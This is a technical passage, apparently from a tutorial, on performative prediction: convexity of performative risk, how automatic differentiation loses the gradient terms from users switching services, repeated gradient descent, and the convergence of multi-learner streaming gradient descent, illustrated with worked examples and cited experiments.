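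For some kinds of shift, the performative risk is convex no matter how strongly the data react to the model. Miller and colleagues use the example of an election forecast that influences turnout. The forecast is $x^\top\theta$, where $x$ contains past polls, and the actual margin is $g(x)+\mu^\top\theta$ plus noise. The forecast error is linear in $\theta$, so its square is convex, and the performative risk under squared loss is therefore convex for every $\mu$.

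In classification, Cyffers and colleagues show that the direction of the shift matters and its strength does not. They consider a linear classifier with score $\theta^\top x$, where only people in the unfavoured class react, by shifting their features by $\Pi\theta$. If $\Pi$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that the shift never lowers their score, the performative risk is convex for the usual classification losses. With one feature and a shift of $\pi\theta$, the logistic loss for a person who starts at $u$ is

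$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,u\theta+\pi\theta^2}\big).$$

If $\pi\ge0$, the exponent is convex in $\theta$, and since $\log(1+e^t)$ is convex and increasing in $t$, the whole expression is convex. If $\pi$ is negative, people move in a direction that makes them easier to classify, and the risk can have several local minima.

Pricing follows the same pattern. If demand for a good falls by $\pi$ units per dollar, the second derivative of the risk is $2\pi$, so the risk is convex however strongly shoppers react. If demand rises with the price, the risk is not convex, even when the effect is tiny. The general condition doesn't cover pricing, because the loss $-\theta z$ is linear in $\theta$, so $\gamma=0$.

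Convexity is sufficient but not necessary for gradient descent to find the optimum. The risk of the shop whose demand collapses at 5 dollars is not convex, but its revenue has a single peak, and descent along the correct gradient finds it. The total user loss in a market is also not convex, even though its distribution term is zero, because swapping two services leaves the total unchanged and most positions in between are worse.

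### Choosing a method

In the table, $n$ is the number of model parameters.

| What the developer knows | Method | Deployments | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The family of the data distribution | PerfGD (Izzo and colleagues) | At least $n$ to start, then 1 per step | Small gradient, for one parameter and normal data with fixed variance | Can't learn about directions it hasn't tried |
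| The family, and test deployments are cheap | Finite differences (Hamaguchi and colleagues) | $2n+1$ per step | Small gradient, for many smooth families | Cost grows with $n$, and noise hides weak reactions |
| The family, and reactions change slowly | Finite differences with reused slopes (Hamaguchi and colleagues) | $2n+1$ once, then 1 or 3 per step | None | Old slopes may no longer be accurate |
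| How each data point moves | Moving-point estimator (Cyffers and colleagues) | 1 per step | Unbiased estimate of the distribution term | Doesn't apply to counts or to losses with jumps |
| A formula for the whole map, with unknown constants | Two-stage or plug-in (Miller and colleagues) | At least $n$ different models for a linear shift, all before optimising | Near-optimal risk if the formula is right and the loss is well behaved | A wrong formula causes errors that more data can't fix |
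| Only the measured risk | Derivative-free | 1 or 2 per estimate, over many steps | Small gradient, or near-optimal risk if the risk is convex | Very noisy, and slow for large $n$ |

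## Checking that a computed gradient is right

Most developers write code for the objective and let a library compute the gradient by automatic differentiation. If users can switch services, the library may return the wrong gradient without an error message. Comparing that gradient with a finite difference reveals the mistake only if the step is large enough for some users to switch.

### How automatic differentiation loses the switchers

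Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to each operation a program runs. *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls* (Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues, 2023) defines the result as the derivative of the operations on the branch the program took. If the code assigns users with an argmin or an if-statement, the assignment is a label or a yes-or-no value, which has no slope, so the library treats every user's choice as a constant and returns only the loss term.

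The code below does this for the uniform example, with 1,000 evenly spaced users and service 2 at 0.7. It uses JAX, a Python library for automatic differentiation.

```
import jax, jax.numpy as jnp

x = (jnp.arange(1000) + 0.5) / 1000

def total_loss(t1, t2=0.7):
    l1, l2 = (x - t1)**2, (x - t2)**2
    return jnp.mean(jnp.minimum(l1, l2))

def own_loss(t1, t2=0.7):
    l1, l2 = (x - t1)**2, (x - t2)**2
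    return jnp.mean(jnp.where(l1 < l2, l1, 0.0))

jax.grad(total_loss)(0.3)   # 0.05
jax.grad(own_loss)(0.3)     # 0.05
```

The first answer is right, but the second should be 0.07 because the library left out the edge part of the own loss, which is 0.02.

The error arises when a user's contribution to the objective jumps when they switch services. A user at the boundary contributes 0.04 to the own loss, and this drops to zero when they leave. The same user contributes 0.04 to the total user loss under either service, so we could write that loss with a conditional, `where(l1 < l2, l1, l2)`, and still get the correct gradient.

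Sornwanee (2026), in *Differentiable Integer Programming is not Differentiable*, gives an example where averaging the derivatives for individual draws produces the wrong gradient. In it, $\epsilon$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a function equals $x$ if $\epsilon<x$ and zero otherwise. The function's average is $x^2$, which has derivative $2x$, but the average of the derivatives for individual draws is only $x$. Sornwanee found this error in a theorem from a 2025 paper on integer programming and in later work that relied on it.

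Good training results are weak evidence that a gradient is correct, because a wrong gradient can also produce them. In a one-dimensional case, Sornwanee shows that the wrong gradient always leads towards the only valid solution. The correct gradient of the same objective can lead to a point that produces invalid solutions more than half the time, because the objective is a poor substitute for the original problem.

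The error is easier to notice when the edge part is the whole gradient. *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026) describes a program that multiplies $x$ by one number below a threshold and by another above it. The threshold appears only in an if-condition, so its computed gradient is always zero. In ten training runs, the threshold stayed at its starting value of 0, although the loss is lowest at the correct value of 1.

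### Comparing with a finite difference

We can check a derivative with a central difference, which compares the objective at equal steps on either side of the current setting, with all users choosing again at each step. With $\theta_1$ at 0.31 and 0.29, the total user loss is 0.0238736 and 0.0228731, respectively. The difference divided by 0.02 is 0.0500, which confirms the automatic derivative. For the own loss, the values at the same two settings are 0.0124020 and 0.0110014, which give a derivative of 0.0700.

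| Objective | Automatic derivative in $\theta_1$ | Central difference, 0.29 to 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Total user loss | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Own loss | 0.0500 | 0.0700 |
| Average loss per user of service 1 | 0.1000 | 0.1167 |
| Market share of service 1 | 0 | 0.5000 |

Another common test is to check that the forward and reverse modes of automatic differentiation, which apply the chain rule in opposite orders, agree. This test would not find the error. Hückelheim and colleagues point out that both modes give the same wrong answer when the problem lies in the function or the branch, and they recommend comparing one mode with finite differences instead.

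### Why a finite sample hides the error

For a finite sample, 0.05 is the correct derivative of the own loss at 0.3, because the boundary lies between two users there and a tiny move of $\theta_1$ makes nobody switch. When the boundary passes a user, the sampled own loss jumps by that user's share of the average, 0.04/1,000 = 0.00004. The boundary passes 500 users per unit of $\theta_1$, so the jumps add up to 0.02 per unit. These jumps make up the whole edge part, so the derivative between them omits it.

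A larger sample makes the jumps smaller and more frequent, but the slope between them stays near 0.05. Hückelheim and colleagues show the same effect in a program that approximates an integral by counting points. More points make the value more accurate, but the automatic derivative remains zero almost everywhere.

A finite difference with a very small step also usually misses the jumps. PyTorch's gradient checker moves each parameter by 0.000001 by default. With 1,000 randomly drawn users, someone switches in only about one check in a thousand. The checker accepts the wrong gradient in the other 999. When someone does switch, it divides a jump of 0.00004 by 0.000002 and gets a derivative of about 20. The average over many checks is correct, but no single check gives a value close to 0.07. A developer could easily dismiss the one failure, because according to the documentation the checker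 may fail at non-differentiable points.

### Choosing the step and reusing the users

The step therefore has to be large enough for several users to switch. With 1,000 users and a step of 0.01 either way, the boundary moves from 0.495 to 0.505 and about 10 users switch. The next table shows the finite difference minus the automatic derivative for the own loss, using 1,000 users drawn at random. This difference should be 0.02.

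| Step either way | Users who switch, on average | Average gap | Random error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.0229 | 0.0027 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.0200 | 0.0063 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0200 | 0.020 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.63 |

Ten switchers are enough to show that something is missing, but not to measure it precisely. The largest step has the least noise but overestimates the gap, because the objective curves between the two settings. Halving the step cuts this curvature error to about a quarter but leaves a genuine edge part roughly the same, so trying several steps helps distinguish the two.

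The same users should appear on both sides of the difference. With a step of 0.01, the finite difference for the own loss then has a random error of about 0.009. Drawing new users for each side raises the error to about 0.045, more than twice the edge part we are looking for, and we would need about 28 times as many users to bring it back down. If users sometimes choose at random, those choices should also match on both sides.

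*An Efficient Finite Difference Method for Parameter Sensitivities* (2011) describes how the variance of a finite-difference estimate generally scales in simulations with jumps. With $R$ runs and a step of $\epsilon$, the variance is of order $1/(R\epsilon^2)$ if the simulations at the two parameter values are independent, and of order $1/(R\epsilon)$ if they share their randomness in a suitable way. Sharing randomness therefore greatly reduces the variance when $\epsilon$ is small, but a smaller step still requires more runs to keep the variance the same.

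A central difference can also agree with an automatic derivative where no gradient exists. In the earlier example with 10% of users exactly at 0.5, the total user loss has a slope of 0.045 to the left and 0.005 to the right. A central difference with a small step gives about 0.025, and so does a library that splits the gradient evenly at ties. Computing a separate difference on each side reveals the kink. *Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation* (Hückelheim, Larson and Menickelly, 2026) presents a JAX tool that finds options within a chosen tolerance of a tie and returns a gradient for each. The tool helps with kinks but doesn't supply the edge parts that come from jumps.

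### Differentiating through the jumps

If the check reveals a missing edge part, the developer can compute it separately. Lee, Yu and Yang (2018), in *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models*, do this for probabilistic models with if-statements. They use automatic differentiation inside each region and add a correction estimated from points drawn on the boundaries.

In one published counterexample, a hidden number $z$ has a standard normal distribution. An observation is normal with variance 1, and its mean is 5 if $z$ is positive and −2 otherwise. After observing 0, we want to approximate the likely values of $z$ by a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1. Automatic differentiation gives a gradient of $-\theta$, so $\theta=0$ looks optimal. The true gradient at $\theta=0$ is about −4.2, because an observation of 0 is much more likely if $z$ is negative.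 The optimal $\theta$ is about −1.45.

Lee and colleagues tested their estimator on three models with between 24 and 80 if-statements. In the runs with the smaller of two step sizes, its variance was at most about 1/36 of the score estimator's. Each step of their estimator took less than 1.72 times as long as a step of the version without the correction, and roughly 4 to 14 times as long as a step of the score estimator. On a model of a room's temperature control, leaving out the correction made the final result worse. The method requires that the program have no loops and that its conditions be linear in the random variables. The uniform example qualifies, because $x^2$ cancels when we compare two squared distances.

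*Systematically Differentiating Parametric Discontinuities* (Bangaru, Michel and colleagues, 2021) introduces Teg, a programming language that differentiates an integral before sampling it, which keeps the terms that come from discontinuities. Ordinary code replaces the integral with a sum over samples and then differentiates the sum. For the share of a uniform population below a boundary $t$, ordinary code gives a derivative of 0, while Teg gives the correct value of 1. The paper checks Teg against finite differences on 95 integrals.

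Bangaru and colleagues also design a bungee cord whose stiffness changes abruptly. Optimisation lowered the loss from 417.49 to 5.50 with the edge parts and to 101.53 without them. Finite differences only lowered it to 402.72, which they attribute to the difficulty of tuning the step size. Finite differences can therefore be too unreliable for optimisation even when they are good enough to check a gradient.

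Teg handles linear conditions automatically, but for most others the programmer has to supply a change of variables. In *Automatic Sampling for Discontinuities in Differentiable Shaders*, Belhe, Mehta and colleagues (2025) remove much of this work for graphics programs. Their method finds boundaries by running the program along random line segments, then compares the values on the two sides. In the market, this comparison would give 0.04 − 0.04 for the total user loss and 0.04 − 0 for the own loss.

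Au and Cao (2025), in *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient*, estimate the edge part from samples near the boundary. They study the probability that an engineering system's response exceeds a failure threshold. The derivative of this probability with respect to a parameter is the density of the response at the threshold times the average rate at which the response there changes with the parameter.

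Market share has the same form if the response is $Y=\ell(x,\theta_2)-\ell(x,\theta_1)$, since users choose service 1 when $Y$ is positive. At $Y=0$ the density is 1.25 and the rate is 0.4, so their product is 0.5. Multiplying this by the boundary user's loss of 0.04 gives the missing 0.02 for the own loss. In a sample of 1,000 evenly spaced users, the 100 closest to the boundary give an estimate of about 0.021, and the closest 20 give about 0.020.

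Other methods smooth the jump so that ordinary automatic differentiation works. *DeGAS* (2026) does this for probabilistic programs with branches, and proves that the smoothed version approaches the original as the smoothing shrinks. *Real Cameras are Radiometric* (2026) blurs the edges of a printed pattern when calibrating a camera. It also rewrites another integral so that the region of integration no longer moves.

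If we replace the argmin in the market with logit choice and set $\alpha=100$, the derivative of the own loss is about 0.0703, close to the correct 0.07. If $\alpha$ is so large that hardly any sampled user is undecided, the automatic derivative usually falls back to about 0.05, for the same reason that a tiny finite-difference step fails.

A programming language could also prohibit differentiating such code. *Sample-Smooth Spaces* (2026) proposes a type system that marks the results of comparisons as unavailable for differentiation. This would expose the error in the own loss, but the system also excludes ordinary maxima, so it would reject the minimum in the total user loss, where automatic differentiation gives the right answer.

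### Checks on a live system

A developer can check the loss term without deploying anything. They keep the current users fixed, evaluate their loss at slightly different parameters, and compare the resulting slope with the automatic derivative. In the uniform example, both are 0.05. This check finds ordinary programming errors in the loss but does not measure switching.

Checking the distribution term requires at least two deployments, usually with different users in each. *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (2022) explains that with independent samples, the variance is of order one over the square of the step. Live checks therefore need larger steps than simulations. For service 1 to measure the derivative of its own loss with a random error of 0.005, about 83,000 users must arrive in the market during each deployment if the step is 0.01. With a step of 0.05,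 about 3,300 are enough, and the error from curvature is still below 0.001.

For a model with many parameters, the developer can move all of them at once in one direction and compare the change in the objective with the change that the computed gradient predicts. This check takes two deployments for any number of parameters. It can miss errors at right angles to the chosen direction, so a direction in which many users are likely to switch is a good choice.

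The service also has to measure the same objective that it differentiated. If it knows the size of the market, it can measure its own loss, but it needs its competitors' data to measure the total user loss. Suppose service 1 correctly computes a gradient of 0.05 for the total user loss but checks it against the loss of its own users. It will measure 0.07 and wrongly conclude that its computation has a bug.

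Showing two versions to random groups at the same time protects the comparison from seasonal changes, but the groups have to include people who use a competitor. A test on existing users alone, with a step of 0.01, would give about 0.061 instead of 0.070, because it includes the users who leave but not those who would join. If the service can only deploy one version at a time, it can return to the first version after the second. If the loss doesn't return to its original value once people have had time to adjust, something other than the model has probably changed.

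| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The automatic derivative is exactly zero for a parameter that affects the outcome | The parameter only affects the assignment of users | Central difference with a step that makes several users switch |
| The two derivatives agree for a tiny step but not for a larger one | A missing edge part, or curvature | Halve the larger step: an edge part stays, while a curvature error falls to about a quarter |
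| The finite difference is occasionally enormous | One user switched during a tiny step | Use a larger step |
| The finite difference varies widely between runs | Different users or random choices on the two sides | Reuse the same users and random numbers |
| The slopes to the left and right differ, even for small steps | Exact ties or identical models | Count the users whose two lowest losses are equal |
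| A live measurement disagrees with a gradient that passed in simulation | A different objective, a change by a competitor, or a wrong model of users | Check whose losses the measurement includes, then redeploy the first model |

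## What gradient descent reaches when the distribution term is left out

A developer who computes gradients with a library that treats the data as fixed gets only the loss term. So does one who keeps training on fresh data without considering how people react. Both repeat the step

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}[\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta_t)],$$

usually with a sample in place of the average. Researchers call this repeated gradient descent. They call the deployment greedy if the developer deploys the new model after every step, and lazy if the developer takes several steps on data from one deployment.

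The procedure stops where the loss term is zero. If the loss is convex, no other model has a lower loss on the current data, so this point is performatively stable. It may still be a poor solution, as in the pricing example, where it is the price at which the shop earns nothing.

### When repeated gradient descent settles

Perdomo and colleagues use the same constants $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ as the convexity condition of Miller and colleagues, except that $\beta$ must also limit how fast $\nabla_\theta\ell$ changes with the parameters. If

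$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

there is exactly one stable point, and full retraining in every round converges to it. The distance shrinks by a factor of at least $\gamma/(\varepsilon\beta)$ per round. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* restates this result together with one by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2020) for greedy gradient steps, each based on a single data point. Under the same condition, the expected squared distance to the stable point falls like $1/T$ over $T$ steps.

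The condition compares the pull of strong convexity toward the stable point with the effect of the shift in the data. Suppose the parameters are a distance $r$ from the stable point. With the stable point's data, strong convexity would pull them back with a strength of at least $\gamma r$. The actual data differ from the stable point's data by at most $\varepsilon r$, which changes the loss term by at most $\beta\varepsilon r$. The net pull is therefore at least $(\gamma-\beta\varepsilon)\,r$.

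For the biased coin with $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$, both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are 2, and the loss term is $1.6\,(\theta-0.25)$, which equals this minimum. With a step size of 0.25, repeated gradient descent moves from 0 to 0.1, then 0.16, then 0.196, and eventually settles at the stable value of 0.25 rather than the optimal value of 0.333.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary for gradient steps to converge. In the earlier squared-loss example, the mean of the data is $a+b\theta$, so $\gamma=\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon=|b|$. Full retraining replaces $\theta$ by $a+b\theta$ and diverges whenever $|b|>1$. A gradient step multiplies the distance from the stable point by $1-\eta(1-b)$. For $b=2$ this factor is $1+\eta$, so gradient steps also diverge. For $b=-2$ it is $1-3\eta$, so small steps converge even though full retraining overshoots further each time.

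No efficient method is known for finding a stable point in general when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that the problem is PPAD-complete once the ratio exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

### How far the stable point is from the optimum

Perdomo and colleagues also bound the cost of settling for a stable point. If the loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex and changes by at most $L_z$ per unit of change in the data, then

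$$\|\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\|\le\frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

To prove the bound, let $r$ be the distance between $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}$. On the data that $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$ produces, strong convexity makes the loss of $\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}$ at least $\gamma r^2/2$ higher than that of $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$. The loss of $\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}$ on the data it produces is no higher than the loss of $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$ on the data $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$ produces. The loss of $\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}$ is therefore at least $\gamma r^2/2$ higher on the data from $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$ than on its own data. Switching between the two datasets changes that loss by at most $L_z\varepsilon r$, so $\gamma r^2/2\le L_z\varepsilon r$, and dividing by $r$ gives the bound.

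For the coin, with $\theta$ between 0 and ½, $L_z$ is 1 and the bound is 0.2. The actual distance is about 0.083, and stopping at the stable point raises the performative risk by only about 0.004. The bound does not apply to the shop, because its loss is linear in the price, so $\gamma$ is zero.

### Losses that are not convex

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the best model for the current data may not be unique, and gradient descent may not find it. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, therefore use a weaker condition. They call a point $\delta$-stationary performatively stable if the squared length of the loss term is at most $\delta$.

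Even this is harder to prove than in ordinary learning, because the loss term need not be the gradient of any function. Li and Wai's example has the loss $\tfrac12\|\theta-z\|^2$ and normal data with mean $A\theta$, where $A$ is a matrix. The loss term is $(I-A)\theta$. If $A$ isn't symmetric, no function has this gradient, since the matrix of second derivatives would have to be $I-A$, and such a matrix is always symmetric. Take

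$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{so that the loss term is}\qquad(\theta_2,\,-\theta_1).$$

This vector is at right angles to $\theta$. In the limit of tiny steps, repeated gradient descent circles the origin forever, and with any fixed step size it spirals outwards. The performative risk is $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ plus a constant, so descent on the full gradient would go straight to the origin.

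Li and Wai replace the missing function with a different one at each step, the loss on the current data. If the loss term has length $g$, a small step of size $\eta$ lowers that loss by at least about $\eta g^2/2$. Deploying the new model then shifts the data, which can raise the loss by up to $L_z\varepsilon$ times the distance moved. With exact gradients that distance is $\eta g$, so the procedure makes net progress until $g$ is about $2L_z\varepsilon$, and $g^2$ ends up of order $\varepsilon^2$. With one random data point per step, noise keeps the parameters moving even when $g$ is small, and the guarantee on $g^2$ weakens to order $\varepsilon$.

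Greedy deployment approaches this level at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. Lazy deployment lowers the level to order $\varepsilon^2$, and it falls further as the developer takes more steps per deployment. The results require a smooth loss. They also require either the Wasserstein condition with a finite $L_z$ or a bounded loss with a limit on how much probability shifts. They hold for any $\varepsilon$, but when $\varepsilon$ is large they guarantee almost nothing.

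### Distribution maps that jump

Everything so far assumes that the data change smoothly with the model. This assumption fails if schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In the earlier example, where the data jump and there is no stable point, the outcome $z$ is 1 if $\theta\le\tfrac12$ and 0 otherwise, and the loss is $(z-\theta)^2$.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms* avoids the problem by letting the developer draw a model at random from all those deployed so far. Such a mixture is performatively stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. For a convex loss, greedy gradient descent yields a mixture that misses this standard by at most

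$$\frac{3GD}{2\sqrt T}$$

on average after $T$ rounds, for any distribution map. $G$ is the largest possible length of $\nabla_\theta\ell$, and $D$ is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters. If the loss is strongly convex, a step size of $1/(\gamma t)$ improves the bound to $G^2(1+\log T)/(2\gamma T)$.

The proof uses a result from online learning that gradient descent has low regret, meaning that its total loss over a long sequence of losses is not much higher than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This holds even if an opponent picks each loss after seeing the current model, so it also holds if the model's own deployment determines the next data point. The remaining term is the difference between the observed losses and their expected values, which averages to zero.

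In the example with the jump, a step size of $1/(2t)$ turns gradient descent into a running average of past outcomes. Starting from 0, it produces the models 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½ and so on. After 1,000 rounds, no fixed model can beat the mixture of these models by more than about 0.008. Almost all the models in the mixture are then close to ½, which is also the optimal point.

Stable points and optimal points don't always coincide. The guarantee also covers the small shop if its weekly sales have an upper limit. In that case, the stable mixture concentrates on the price that yields zero profit.

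### The market as an exception

When users choose the service with the lowest loss, the loss term is the whole gradient of the total user loss, by Lemma 4.3. Repeated gradient descent is then ordinary gradient descent on the total user loss, even though no service accounts for users who switch. This does not require users to react weakly. The descent can't circle, because the total user loss falls along its path. In the uniform example, the two off-diagonal entries in the matrix of second derivatives are both −0.2, and they must be equal for a true gradient.

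Convexity then makes stable and stationary points the same, as Su and Dean observe in their Remark 4.2. If every service has some users, then at a stationary point the average gradient over each service's current users is zero. Because the loss is convex, each service's model is the best one for those users, so the models together are performatively stable. Conversely, at a stable point every loss term is zero, and so is the gradient. In the uniform example, the only such point with $\theta_1<\theta_2$ is at 0.25 and 0.75, which is also the optimum.

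The remark also describes stationary points as local minima, but some are not. For example, if users are spread evenly over a unit square and the loss is squared distance, two services at $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ and $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$ divide the square along its diagonal, and each sits at the average position of its users. This point is stable and stationary, with a total user loss of about 0.111. But if the dividing line rotates slightly and each service moves to the new average position of its users, the loss falls. It reaches about 0.104 when the line is vertical or horizontal.

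A local minimum may not be the best one either. Suppose three equally large groups of users sit close to 0, 4 and 10. Services at 2 and 10 are at a local minimum with a total user loss of about 2.7. Services at 0 and 7 are at another, with a loss of about 6. The users at 4 are 3 away from the service at 7 and 4 away from the service at 0, so they keep choosing the service at 7, and small steps can't escape this minimum.

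### MSGD, one user at a time

Su and Dean's algorithm, Multi-learner Streaming Gradient Descent (MSGD), uses a single user per step:

1. A user $x$ arrives from the population.
2. With probability $1-\zeta$ the user picks the service with the lowest loss, and otherwise one of the $k$ services at random.
3. The chosen service $i$ replaces $\theta_i$ by $\theta_i-\eta^t\nabla\ell(x,\theta_i)$. The other services do nothing.

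A service stores no past data, shares nothing with competitors and does not need to know $\zeta$.

The expected step of service $i$ is the sum of its possible steps, each weighted by its probability. A deliberate user from its group arrives with probability $(1-\zeta)\,a_i$ and a random one with probability $\zeta/k$. These probabilities are the weights on the two parts of the gradient in Lemma 4.3, so the expected change in $\theta_i$ is $-\eta^t\,\nabla_{\theta_i}f_\zeta(\Theta)$. A service with few users takes few steps, so the share $a_i$ enters the expected change without the service having to estimate it.

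A single step can still increase the total user loss. In the uniform example, two services start at 0.3 and 0.7, with $\zeta=0$ and a step size of 0.1. The expected change in $\theta_1$ is $-0.1\times0.05=-0.005$, towards 0.25. But if the next user is at 0.45, service 1 moves right to 0.33, and the total user loss rises from about 0.0233 to 0.0252. A convergence proof has to show that such errors average out, even though each step also changes who the next users will be.

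### Two proofs that MSGD converges

Su and Dean's Theorem 5.2 shows that the objective converges to some value with probability 1 under their first three assumptions (distinct models, a well-behaved convex loss, and step sizes whose squares have a finite sum). It also shows that if the other three assumptions hold too and the step size is $\eta_c/t$ for a constant $\eta_c$, the models converge to the set of stationary points with probability 1.

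The proof of the first part starts from the smoothness of the objective, which gives

$$\text{change in the objective in one step}\;\le\;B-A-C.$$

$A$ is the progress along the gradient and is never negative. $B$ is the progress that may be lost because the step has finite length, and is at most $\tfrac12\beta L^2(\eta^{t+1})^2$. $C$ is the error from using one user instead of the average, and its expected value is zero because the expected step follows the gradient.

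The objective minus the sum of all the terms $B$ so far is a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is never above its current one. The loss can't be negative and the terms $B$ have a finite sum, so the sequence has a lower bound, and a standard theorem implies that it converges. The objective therefore converges too.

The second part is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the gradient for service $i$ keeps returning to a length of at least $\epsilon$. Since no user's gradient is longer than $L$, the service then receives the next user with probability at least $\epsilon/L$. Over a stretch with a small enough total step size, the models move so little that the gradient stays above $\epsilon/2$. The probability also stays above $\epsilon/(2L)$ because of the limit on nearly indifferent users. With a probability of at least 5/6, the service receives enough users during the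 stretch to lower the objective by a fixed amount. The objective can't fall by that amount infinitely often if it converges.

Narang and colleagues give a different proof, which also covers users with a fixed favourite service. They treat MSGD as a noisy approximation of the differential equation

$$\frac{d\Theta}{ds}=-\nabla f(\Theta),$$

where $s$ is the sum of the step sizes so far. Along a solution,

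$$\frac{df}{ds}=-\|\nabla f(\Theta)\|^2,$$

so the total user loss falls until the gradient is zero. In the uniform example, services that start at 0.3 and 0.7 follow the solution $\theta_1=0.25+0.05\,e^{-s}$ and $\theta_2=1-\theta_1$.

A theorem from stochastic approximation gives conditions under which the noisy steps end up where the equation's solutions do. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the models can move as far as necessary, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The gradient must also vary smoothly enough, and the models must stay in a bounded region, which Narang and colleagues assume. The proof allows step sizes such as $t^{-0.7}$, whereas the second part of Su and Dean's theorem needs $\eta_c/t$. Learners that each follow their own gradient often cycle or diverge, but these converge because they all descend the same function.

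### Experiments with films and census data

Su and Dean test MSGD on two datasets. The first contains the 200 most-rated films from MovieLens and 69,474 users, each described by five numbers that summarise their taste. A service predicts a user's ratings, and the loss is the average squared error over the films the user rated. The second contains 47,777 people aged 16 to 90 from the 2018 census data for Alabama. A service uses 16 features to predict whether a person has a job, and the loss is the logistic loss. Su and Dean hold out a fifth of these people for testing.

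Both experiments use three services, a step size of $1/t$, and five levels of random choice: 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. For comparison, Su and Dean run a version in which every service updates on every user, as if all the services shared their data.

MSGD converges in all these settings. When most users choose deliberately, it reaches a lower total user loss than the version with shared data, even though each service trains on data from only about a third of the users. Sharing gives every service the same training data, so the services can't specialise. When most users choose at random, specialising no longer helps much, and sharing does better because every service learns from three times as much data. When users choose deliberately, the shared version also settles more slowly than MSGD, even when its total movement is divided by three to allow for the extra updates.

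On the census data with no random choice, MSGD is more accurate than the shared version on each service's own users with two, four and six services, and this accuracy rises with the number of services. On the whole population, MSGD is less accurate, and its accuracy sometimes falls as training continues. With 10% random choice, going from two to four services lowers accuracy even on the services' own users. Su and Dean suggest that each service then receives too little data. In a separate test, results improve when six users arrive at each step instead of one, as expected from a less noisy gradient.

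These experiments confirm that the services reach low loss when users choose well. They also show that each service gets worse for the people who don't use it, which the total user loss does not measure.

### A zero gradient and a bad model

Narang and colleagues prove that this second effect can be arbitrarily large. In their Theorem 2, users follow a fixed favourite service with probability $\tau$. For any $\tau\ge\tfrac12$ and any positive $\epsilon<\Gamma$, there is such a market in which some model has a population risk (average loss over the whole population) of at most $\epsilon$, but MSGD leaves one service with a population risk of at least $\Gamma$.

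The construction has two groups and two services, and each group prefers a different service. Each user has a feature $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and an outcome $y$. The first group is 1% of the population and has $y=9x$, while the other 99% have $y=-x$. A service predicts $y$ as $\theta x$, and the loss is the squared error, so a group whose true slope is $b$ has an average loss of $(b-\theta)^2$.

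| Slope $\theta$ | Loss in the 1% group | Loss in the 99% group | Population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| −1 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.9 | 98.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The best single model for everyone has a slope of −0.9 and a population risk of 0.99. MSGD takes the services to slopes of 9 and −1, where each predicts perfectly for its own users. The gradient is zero there, and so is the total user loss, which is the lowest possible total. But the first service has a population risk of 99, which is 100 times that of the best single model. A smaller first group with a steeper slope can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

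When $\tau$ is above ½, the services can't settle anywhere else. Suppose $\tau=0.6$ and the users who choose by loss swap services, so that those in the large group use the first service and those in the small group use the second. The best slopes for the resulting mixtures are about −0.85 and −0.93. Users in the large group prefer the slope closer to −1, so they would leave the first service for the second, and the swap undoes itself. Similar contradictions rule out arrangements in which all these users choose the same service. (At exactly $\tau=\tfrac12$, the swap would give both services the same slope, and the printed argument doesn't cover that case.)

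When loyalty is lower, the starting point matters. If $\tau=0.3$, the swapped arrangement is also stationary, with slopes of about −0.96 and −0.77. Both services then have a population risk close to 1, so either would work reasonably well for anyone. But users as a whole are worse off, because their total loss is about 0.98 instead of zero.

This population lacks the density that the convergence theorem assumes, because all its users lie on two lines in the $(x, y)$ plane. Adding a little noise to $y$ would give it a density and hardly change the numbers.

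Narang and colleagues let a service learn from its competitors' predictions so that it can serve people whose data it never sees. Before training, the service samples features from the whole population, queries other services for predictions on them, and stores these predictions as labels. During training, it mixes steps on these predicted labels, with weight $p$, into its usual MSGD steps. The method still converges, and with enough queries the population risk is at most of the order of $(1+1/p)$ times the lowest attainable risk, plus the mean squared error of the predicted labels. The labels must therefore be accurate, for instance because they come from a known market leader or from each person's favourite service. Narang and colleagues test the method on MovieLens and the Alabama census data, with five services each, and on Amazon reviews, with nine. Without predicted labels, several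 services do much worse on the whole population than a model trained on all the data. In one census setup, the worst service reaches about 47% accuracy, compared with 79% for that model. When one service queries favourite services and uses $p=0.8$, its census accuracy rises from about 60% to 78%. On MovieLens, its squared error falls from about 6.2 to 3.5 as $p$ increases. About 50 queries are enough for most of the gain on the census data.

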